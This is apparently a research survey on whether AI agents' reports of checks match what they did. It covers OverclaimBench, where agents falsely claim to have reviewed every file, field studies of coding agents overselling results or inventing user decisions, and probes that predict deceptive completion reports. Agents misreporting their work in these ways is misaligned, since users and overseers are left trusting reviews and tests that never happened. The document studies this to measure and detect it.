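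Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does with only the text of the prompt, but related studies suggest that this comparison matters. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a separate program that saw only the text of a request could identify which of several tools the request called for about as well as a reading of the model's activations could. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.962 for a probe of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A similar probe still reached 0.817 after the premises were removed from the input, so about two thirds of the first probe's advantage over chance could be obtained from the conclusion alone.

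The same worry applies to the studies of need, where a probe may only be detecting the long numbers in trillion-scale multiplication. Sun and colleagues' probe still worked within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs of at least 0.83, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But they acknowledge that they have not ruled out surface cues. When they applied one model's probe to search questions from other benchmarks without refitting it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

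Steering partly answers the objection, because it shows that some of what the activations contain affects the call. In 56–78% of tool pairs, depending on the model, Wu and colleagues switched the model's choice to the tool they had picked, even though the original choice could be predicted from the request's text. However, steering pushes the activations, often by several times the normal difference, so it doesn't show that the choice was already fixed in an ordinary run.

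The best evidence against an early commitment comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which included a text-only comparison. Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision at once, with an AUROC of 0.997.

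Mendi and Bent point out that a probe at the end of the reasoning may only be detecting a conclusion the model has just written down. That doesn't affect the low figure from the start of the reasoning. They also replaced some or all of the reasoning with meaningless filler, and found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect on the decision. So in this task, the model seems to have reached its decision partly by reasoning.

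Speaking up in a conversation isn't a tool call, and the conversations were synthetic. Still, the two sets of results could both hold if the timing of the decision depends on how much the prompt reveals about the right choice. A volume control can't play a song, so a model can settle that request almost immediately. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether a group needs correcting, and the text-only classifier did poorly. If this is right, early decisions should be most common where the choice is obvious. A model would be less likely to decide before reasoning to test a doubtful step halfway through a long proof, since that step doesn't exist when the model starts.

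The probes used by Esakkiraja and colleagues also became less accurate early in the reasoning, around 5% of the way through the trace, after a strong reading before the first token. Their accuracy then recovered. The dip doesn't prove that the decision reopened, although a settled decision might be expected to give a steady reading. The activations at each token also have to support the next word, which early in a trace may be part of a routine restatement of the request. The model can still draw on the earlier positions, where the information was clear. In a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the dip was similar but the early readings agreed less with the final decision.

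All of these studies used models with downloadable weights, because the methods need access to the models' activations. The main results on reasoning come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the tool-call studies had 70 billion. No one outside the companies that run the leading commercial models knows whether tool calls are determined equally early in those models.

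### Sentences that change the next step

In at least some models, a sentence about using a tool can influence whether a call comes next, which should not happen if such words were only an after-effect of the decision. Sun and colleagues began the model's response with a sentence chosen according to their probe, either "I need to use a tool for this question" or "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and then let the model continue freely. Across six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. The Qwen models largely followed the sentence, but the Llama models partly ignored it.

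Cheng and colleagues had the models answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, and only then solve the problem. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, this changed whether the model called the tool in 49% of problems, compared with the ordinary prompt. The model then acted against its own answer only 2% of the time. The question itself may have caused some of the change, and consistency varied, with Qwen3-4B acting against its answer on 36% of the factual questions. But the result fits the simplest account of how these models work, in which everything a model has written becomes part of the text it continues from.

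*PRIOR* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It examined models after reinforcement learning and found that, in two of three training conditions, the runs that still used tools had longer reasoning before each call. This is consistent with the reasoning helping the model plan the call, although longer reasoning is not necessarily more useful.

A model that says it will call a tool may still fail to do so. When Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models said they would call one but then failed to produce a valid call. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Yet the probe could predict from these models' activations which tasks needed a tool.

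The evidence supports a weaker version of the view stated at the start of this section. A tendency to call a tool often exists before the model writes anything, and the reasons the model gives may leave out what produced that tendency. But what the model writes can still strengthen, redirect or replace the tendency. "Let's verify numerically" may partly result from a call the model was already likely to make and partly cause that call, and nobody has measured how much each effect contributes for checking phrases.

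### Activations before a false report

These experiments concern the decision to call a tool. A report such as "I have checked every file" comes after the calls, and its truth depends on what is already in the transcript, so the relevant question is whether the model's activations differ between true and false reports. Nobody appears to have published a study probing a model as it writes "I have checked" or a similar phrase.

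Two studies come close to testing this. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used activations from before an agent's decisive step to predict whether it would act honestly or deceptively. Steering towards honesty turned 56.0% of a selected set of deceptive runs into honest ones. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined false claims that a task was complete. Its agents worked on tasks such as reading a file, and in many runs the file was missing or the tool didn't work. A probe separated false completion reports from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93 in three models, while other language models that read the transcripts reached at most 0.84. The probe's score was often high before the agent wrote its report.

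This doesn't show that the agent had decided to mislead anyone, and Xu, Song and colleagues explicitly avoid that conclusion. The probe may also be detecting the agent's situation rather than the report it is about to give. Every false report came from a task the researchers had made impossible, while many of the faithful ones came from separate tasks that worked normally, so a probe could do well by detecting a missing file. For Qwen3-14B, removing the activations from the first step, before the agent had done anything, also reduced the probe's performance more than removing those from the final step. This suggests that the probe relied partly on the type of task.

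A more direct test would use only runs in which a check failed or never happened, and compare the agents that reported this with those that claimed to have checked. The researchers would apply the probe to the activations at the words "I have checked" and see whether it did better than a classifier given only the transcript.

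## How often a claimed check took place

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, measures how often agents falsely report that they checked every file. It gives each agent a collection of files to review, then compares the agent's account of the review with its transcript, which shows which files it opened.

### Reviews with unread files

The test has five scenarios, each of which asks for a one-page brief.

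| Scenario | Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Find the main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Decide what to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
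| Sprint planning | Pick the most urgent work from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The prompts did not pressure the agents to cut corners or hide anything, and they included a request to describe how the agent had scoped its review. The agents could have read everything, since even the largest collection filled only 76% of the smallest limit on how much text any of the eight proprietary models can take in at once.

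Those eight models ran in their companies' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Four other models, with downloadable weights, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

A script worked out which files each agent had touched. It counted a file as touched if the agent had received even one line unique to that file. When an agent left any file in a review untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's closing message and saved report, alongside lists of the touched and untouched files, and classified the agent's account as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of these reviews eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Most disagreements were between omissions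 and overclaims, which both count as misleading. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge's task was fairly narrow because the script had already established what the agent left unread.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either explicitly claimed full coverage (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The other 19.6% admitted the gap. The table gives the number of runs of each kind. Every model had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40.

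| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit overclaims | Omissions | Admissions | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
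| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

The models misled in different ways. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap in its coverage or denied it. Grok seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. Grok ranks as by far the most honest model in the table if only false statements are counted. When omissions are included, it gave 62 misleading reports in 100 runs, the same number as Sonnet 5 and many more than Opus 5.

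Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. The omissions were subtler. After a release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model what is in it. Opus 5 gave a much better account of one of its proof reviews, stating how many proofs it had read line by line and calling 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

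Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines, so requiring more than one line per file would probably reveal more false claims of a full reading.

The GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims, but they still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The reviews were long but possible to complete, so training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

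### Defects in the unread files

Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and listed every line an agent would need to see to identify each one. Reviews that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for reviews with an omission and 58.2% for reviews with an explicit overclaim.

The false claims themselves probably didn't cause these misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the necessary lines and only 1.8% when they had not, so most of the difference is explained by whether they read those lines. Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But a user who knows that 113 proofs remain unread can ask for another pass, while one who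 receives a report claiming a full reading has no obvious reason to.

### Reviews divided among subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they pass parts of a review to subagents. They ran three Claude and three GPT models on the same scenarios, forbidding subagents in 600 runs and requiring them in another 600. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

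| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, out of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

A third fewer reports were misleading when subagents did some of the reading. The number of misleading reports fell for five of the six models and rose slightly for Sonnet 5, from 45 to 48. However, a larger share of the incomplete reviews was misleading, so Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. That is right for incomplete reviews, but users care about all the reports they receive.

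The increase among incomplete reviews is also hard to interpret, because different reviews were incomplete in the two conditions. Opus 5 had 28 incomplete reviews without subagents and 6 with them. Those six may have been unusually difficult, so the higher rate doesn't show that delegation made the model less honest about the same work. Still, delegation adds a way for reports to be wrong, because the main agent may lack information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

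### Tasks chosen to be demanding

OverclaimBench shows that agents will misreport a long review even when the task is feasible and nothing in the prompt encourages them to. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It has only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues built them around large collections, nested folders and defects spread across several files, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim in simpler scenarios.

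They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models than for others, though Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share. Some agents may also have recognised the test and behaved better than they would for a real user, in which case the measured rates are too low.

### Real coding sessions

Field studies examine work that developers wanted done, rather than tasks chosen for a study. Several use *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log them. The developers mostly used Claude Code.

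Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had Claude Opus 5 judge 4,788 of these sessions and 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the lab that published the study. An agent was "overselling" if its messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported. For example, an agent would be overselling if it claimed that tests pass without running any, or reported success while leaving out an error.

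A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page required a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the code for the link and knew that the update had gone live, and the user could check the page at a glance.

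The judge found overselling of some kind in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%. The severe rate for the two collections together is about 1%. Transluce summarises it as around 2% in a study of 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone.

The severe rate is probably more trustworthy than the 34.7%. While developing the rubric, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every verdict of severe overselling, but not against the milder verdicts. They revised the rubric after reviewing the disagreements.

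Yang and colleagues used a different method and got a similar figure, finding an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. They sampled 435 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the agent's earlier actions. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. Of the reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim. They also tested a detector on 2,356 claims from the reports, and its accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

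Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claim go wrong in a separate set of claims, which agents had conceded were wrong when users challenged them. They sorted the 339 claims they could classify into eleven subtypes. The subtypes' shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Claiming completeness when a required part is missing (110); promising behaviour under conditions that the code does not handle (71); treating an intermediate result as proof that something works (56) |
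| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities (11); wrong account of the agent's actions (13); wrong results of checks (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Causes without enough evidence (25); incorrect rules about how software behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source of information (3); wrong object (13); wrong version (12) |

Only 3.8% of the claims were wrong accounts of the agent's actions, and some of those described an action that did occur but changed less than the agent reported. So few of the errors that users caught were wholly invented checks. But users are much more likely to notice a missing feature than a missing test. If the code works, they may never find out that the agent didn't test it, so invented checks could be more common than this sample suggests.

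### An attempt to match claims with actions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) came closest to measuring invented actions in real sessions. They extracted 20,641 claims from the final messages in SWE-chat and searched the logs for actions that supported them. Simple rules settled about half of the claims, such as those that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. By this method, 35.3% of the claims had no support.

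The method then failed its validation. Of 99 claims, the model found support for 66 and a human reader for only 36. They agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%, though they regard it as a lower bound because the model found support for too many claims. A true claim can also lack support in a log. For example, an agent might report that it "added 62 new tests" when the log shows only a few edits and no way to count the tests.

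Some of the hand-checked cases are much clearer. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review), but its log contained only commands for inspecting earlier work. The 99 claims came from those the rules could not settle, so the low rate at which the human reader found support for them does not apply to reports in general. But the examples show that agents in real sessions sometimes claim checks they have not made.

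Some claims of checks that never took place may come from the agent's own plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed from their stated plans, their final reports tended to resemble the plan more closely than the work they had done. Across 2,327 sessions, the correlation was 0.55. For example, an agent might say it will edit a file and run the tests, skip the tests, and then report doing both.

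The correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't show that this happened often. The researchers compared only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, so they could not tell whether a particular planned test appeared in the report. Sorting errors could also produce part of the pattern. If an agent planned, ran and reported a test, but the software put the test in the wrong category, the agent would seem to have abandoned its plan but reported it anyway.

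### Accurate reports that leave out most of the work

An agent's report can omit most of its actions without being false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final messages referred to an average of only 9.4% of their actions in the 5,115 sessions, out of 5,851, that had the necessary records. The share was only slightly lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so omitting most actions was normal and not a sign that the work had gone badly.

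The percentage is low mostly because reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfectly accurate report with four claims could therefore refer to only 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. If an agent ran the tests ten times, a single sentence about them would count as a reference to only one action. Developers wouldn't want a sentence about every file the agent opened, so this measure is a poor test of whether reports leave out anything important.

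Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this more directly by asking what someone could learn from the agents' reports. They wrote questions about the progress, failures, decisions and risks in 37 coding tasks. A language model scored 52.0% when it answered from the reports and 92.7% when it answered from the full record of the agents' work. The agents that had done the work scored 93.6% on the same questions.

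In one task, an agent found that some users might get a server error after changing their password and then visiting the site from another device. The agent's reports did not explain this risk, so a reader could not have known to ask about it, although the agent could probably have answered.

The full record had an advantage because the questions came from it, and many of them were about details that a supervisor might not need. But the gap was still 36.1 percentage points on questions that two language models had both labelled as relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The gap also remained on the final questions about 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix. The reader scored 57.1% on these questions with the reports and 91.9% with the full record.

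Human annotators then looked at a sample of the facts that readers could not recover from the reports. They estimated that the agents had mentioned 55–59% of these facts without enough detail and left out 34–42% entirely. For example, one agent mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but did not say that it had written two test scripts with different purposes. Even if everything in such a report is true, the reader doesn't know what the agent tested.

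Whether a report with little detail misleads depends on what the user asked for. Leaving out a list of opened files is normal after a small bug fix. In OverclaimBench, the user had asked for a review and a description of what it covered, so not mentioning the unread files gave a false impression.

### Why the rates differ

The table lists the main figures. The 9.4% measures how much of the work appears in a report, so it can't be compared directly with the others, which measure how often a report is wrong.

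| Study | Out of | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | Misleading reports | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | Misleading reports | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | Explicit overclaims | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-chat reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
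| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions in SWE-chat sessions | Actions mentioned in the report | 9.4% |

The figures vary in large part because their denominators differ. The 80.4% excludes every review in which the agent touched all the files, and including those reviews lowers it to 54.6%. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 20,000 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, not of the sessions. That share grew over time, but misalignment as a whole became less common, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent.

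The difference between 34.7% and 1.8% comes from the severity threshold, which only about one in nineteen of the oversold sessions met. Yang and colleagues had no such threshold. In one of the cases they analysed, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when four additions had brought it to 10. That claim is unfaithful, but it gives little reason to distrust the rest of the agent's work.

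However, severity can't explain why explicit overclaims were so common in OverclaimBench. Under Transluce's rubric, reporting steps that never occurred is flagrant and therefore severe. The agent that read one proof and claimed to have read 240 would almost certainly count as severe. Many of the benchmark's false claims are of this kind, yet severe overselling was rare in the real sessions.

The studies also differ in what they count as a fault. Yang and colleagues include faulty explanations of how software behaves, even if the agent described its own actions correctly. Transluce counts a misleading claim even if the agent corrects it later. It does not try to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent should have done more. Omissions are easier to count in OverclaimBench because the user asks for a review of a fixed set of files.

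Given these differences, the agreement between 34.7% and 37.2% is encouraging. A language model produced one figure and human annotators the other, so it seems likely that about a third of the SWE-chat sessions contained a false or unsupported claim about the work. But the two studies used the same collection of sessions and mostly the same agent. About 78% of the sessions that Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in OverclaimBench. That benchmark's 35.9% for explicit overclaims is close to both figures by coincidence, since easier scenarios would have lowered it.

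The rate of overselling varies greatly with the kind of work. Transluce applied the same rubric and judge to both of its collections and found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in its own sessions. The models may also have differed between the two collections, and developers at an AI research lab may give agents clearer or narrower tasks.

Small coding tasks also seem to produce fewer invented checks than long reviews. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and agent software through six small scenarios, three times each. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. This happened in 5 of 18 runs with Google's Gemini CLI and 2 of 18 with Claude Code, but never with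 most combinations. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could read the tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims, including messages that claimed completion when the work had passed none of the hidden tests.

The effort a check requires could explain much of this contrast. An agent can run a test suite with one command and get a short result, whereas reading 240 proofs requires processing hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it can claim to have done either in one sentence. Greenblatt of Redwood Research likewise notes that his demanding tasks probably make this kind of misbehaviour more common and more visible than in typical use.

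## Whether a check that ran supports the claim and changes the answer

A model may run a check that doesn't support its claim, such as a finite search when the claim needs a proof. The check may also leave the answer unchanged. To study these cases, researchers need a way to judge whether the evidence supports a claim without relying on whether the claim is true.

### One missing field

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, built such a test from small tables. Each table lists five candidates, and the model has to decide whether exactly one qualifies. One field that could matter reads NOT_SUPPLIED, which the instructions define as unknown, not false. The instructions also forbid assumptions, allow one tool call that would reveal the value, and give the exact location to request. The model then either names a candidate as established or answers "not established".

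Suppose a candidate needs a "yes" in three fields to qualify. Anna has all three, Ben has two and a missing value, and the others each have a "no". If Ben's missing value is "no", Anna is the only one who qualifies. If it is "yes", two people qualify and the right answer is "not established". A model that names Anna without making the tool call to look up Ben's missing value has guessed.

Bronder's detection rule needs only the table and the final answer, not the true value of the missing field. A program fills in each possible value for that field and works out the right answer each time. If the answers differ, the missing value matters, and the program counts any candidate named in the final answer as an unsupported claim.

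Naming Anna therefore counts as unsupported even when she is the right answer, because the model saw the same table either way and that table did not settle the answer. If only wrong answers counted as faults, the same guess could be a fault or not depending on a value the model never saw.

Two models, run on local software, each gave 512 first responses, two for each of 256 prompts. Qwen3-32B made the call in 469 responses, ran out of space in 4 and answered without the call in 39. It made an unsupported claim in 33 of those 39. In one trace, the model wrote that the missing field could matter, but then didn't count the candidate because it couldn't confirm a "yes", an inference the instructions had ruled out. The unsupported claims were partly a matter of chance, because 29 of the 31 prompts that led to one did so in only one of the two attempts. Gemma 4 made the call all 512 times, so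 it made no unsupported claims.

### The same reply with and without evidence

Bronder then tested how a check would have affected Qwen's 33 claims. For each one, he rebuilt the conversation up to the claim and continued it three times, using the same random seed but a different tool reply each time. The replies differed only in a one-character code that the prompt had explained.

| Tool's reply | What Qwen did |
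|---|---|
| A value that ruled out the claim | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported the claim | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |

The codes changed meaning from prompt to prompt, so Qwen can't have followed a fixed rule such as withdrawing the claim whenever it saw an "A". Since nothing else differed between the replies, the evidence must have caused the withdrawals.

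An empty tool reply matters most for anyone reading a transcript, because the transcript still shows a tool call at the right location followed by a confident answer. If the model wrote "I queried the missing field", that would be true, but its conclusion would have no more support than before the call. The final answer is also the same as when the tool confirms the claim, so a reader can tell the two cases apart only by the content of the tool's reply.

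In a separate experiment with 64 tables, Bronder automated the remedy. Qwen obtained the evidence itself in 41 cases, answered "not established" in 2 and made an unsupported claim in 21. Of those 21 claims, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck, so a grader who checked only accuracy would have missed the 11. A program applied the detection rule to each final answer and fetched the missing value whenever the rule flagged a claim. Qwen then corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, which now had evidence. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

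These results come from one independent researcher, two local setups and artificial tables. With the same Qwen setup, unsupported claims made up a third of the responses in the 64-table experiment but only 6% in the larger one, so neither figure shows how common they are in ordinary use. Gemma ran with sampling settings chosen for Qwen, which may have affected how often it made the call. Bronder tested corrections only from a named candidate to "not established". The detection rule works because a program can list every possible value of the missing field, which nobody can do for a claim like "the plugin should start normally".

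### Evidence against an earlier answer

A larger study suggests that most but not all models respond to decisive evidence as Qwen did. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. They put the wrong answer back into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement, then supplied passages from a fixed collection of documents. Some sets of passages contained the right answer, while others covered the same topic without containing it.

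When the earlier statement was a confident "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer, three of the four models were 92 to 95 percentage points more accurate with the answer-bearing passages than with the neutral ones. The fourth, Nemotron, was 57 points more accurate. The earlier wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy with the answer-bearing passages from 73.2% to 57.2%, while the other three models lost two points or less.

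Pressure from a user lowered accuracy more. When the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3%. Another model, gpt-oss, became 12.6 points less accurate, though it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. A check can therefore return the right evidence without changing the answer, depending on the model and on what someone has already asserted.

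Pagadala and colleagues also let two of the models search for themselves, on about 25 questions each. Even when the researchers placed the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. In the other runs, an agent could still truthfully say "I searched for this." Placing the decisive passage directly in the model's context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage.

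Nemotron gained less partly because it didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but continued until it reached the 20-round limit, and then returned no answer.

Finding more relevant documents didn't improve accuracy much either. In a comparison on 100 questions, giving the agents 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant documents that appeared in their results by 8.6 points. Accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points.

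### Searches that settle only some of the conditions

Many questions have several conditions, and an agent can check one of them thoroughly and neglect the rest. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "illusory completion" for when an agent treats a question as settled although some conditions remain open or the evidence contradicts them. They tested search agents on 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions.

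Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each run step by step. For every candidate answer and condition, it recorded whether the search results satisfied the condition, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent had affirmed the condition, denied it or not addressed it. An answer was "underverified" if the search results failed to establish at least one condition. When people reviewed a sample of these verdicts, their judgements matched 93% of the time.

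Suppose a user asks for a novelist who trained as a doctor, was born in Porto and won a certain prize. The ledger can reveal four kinds of failure:

- Bare assertion: the agent writes that the novelist was born in Porto, but no search result supports this.
- Overlooked refutation: a search result gives Lisbon as the birthplace, and the agent keeps the candidate anyway.
- Stagnation: the agent repeats searches that add nothing new and then answers with a condition still open.
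- Premature exit: the agent answers without ever addressing the birthplace.

The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. 19.1% of its answers were both correct and underverified, so about a third of its correct answers lacked evidence for some condition, much like the lucky answers in Bronder's tables. More intensive training didn't remove every kind of failure. Among the agents trained by reinforcement learning, the stronger ones made fewer bare assertions and premature exits but overlooked refutations more often.

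An underverified answer can still have good grounds. A model may have learned from its training data that the novelist was born in Porto, but the ledger counts only what the agent retrieved. This strict standard is right for judging a claim to have checked something, but it probably overstates how often the agents answered without good grounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes research that found that, on established tests, leading agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. In such a run, the search can add support for the answer without having determined it.

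Ko and colleagues separated these two effects by making an agent built on gpt-oss-120b continue searching when it would have stopped, which raised the average run from 43.8 turns to 70.5. The share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 52.9%, and the share that were both correct and fully verified rose from 17% to 32%. But accuracy rose only from 39.1% to 41.3%. The additional searches mostly found support for answers that were already right.

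The same agent did better when it was shown, after each step, which conditions were still open. It was right 50.7% of the time, with 49.8% of its answers underverified, and it needed no more turns than before. The list of open conditions apparently helped it find better candidates, whereas longer searching mainly kept it on its first candidate. Tongyi DeepResearch benefited much less, with accuracy rising by 2.2 points.

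Training can also make agents finish more often without making their answers correct as often. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 50.7% to 96.0%, but its accuracy remained far below its completion rate. Some runs failed because the agent didn't combine the relevant evidence it had already retrieved.

### Tool output that misdescribes the check

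Even an agent that accurately reports what a tool returned can misinform the user, because the agent sees the tool's work only through the returned text, and that text can be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes several cases in a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches, but the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool read only the first million characters of a text but reported that it had searched the "FULL text".

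Jeffries wrote up each real tool result in two ways, one with the misleading wording and one that stated the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question using one version or the other. The table shows how many of the 120 answers in each cell contained an unsupported claim.

| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
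| Scope: how much text the tool had searched | 120 | 9 |
| Completeness: how many matches existed | 74 | 0 |
| Uncertainty: that a page number was only an estimate | 120 | 24 |
| Provenance: which numbering system an identifier came from | 120 | 113 |

The underlying result was the same in both versions, so the wording caused the difference. But the versions differed in more than the facts they disclosed. In the example Jeffries prints for scope, the misleading version permits the agent to report the term as absent from the transcript, and the clear version forbids it, so it's hardly surprising that agents given the misleading version made the false claim every time. Jeffries acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions.

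The wording may also explain why provenance barely improved. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number is also the number of some unrelated scan. The users in these cases wanted a scan number, which the output didn't contain. In the printed example, the clear version only changes "1064" to "doc:1064" and adds no note that the scan number is missing. Only 7 of the 120 answers mentioned that it was missing, while most gave the document number as if it were a scan number. A fuller warning might have worked better, so the result doesn't show that agents can't keep track of where an identifier came from.

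Misleading tool output also leads a second model reviewing the answer to accept false claims. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as one claiming that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 reviews where the output was worded misleadingly and rejected them in all 90 where it was worded clearly.

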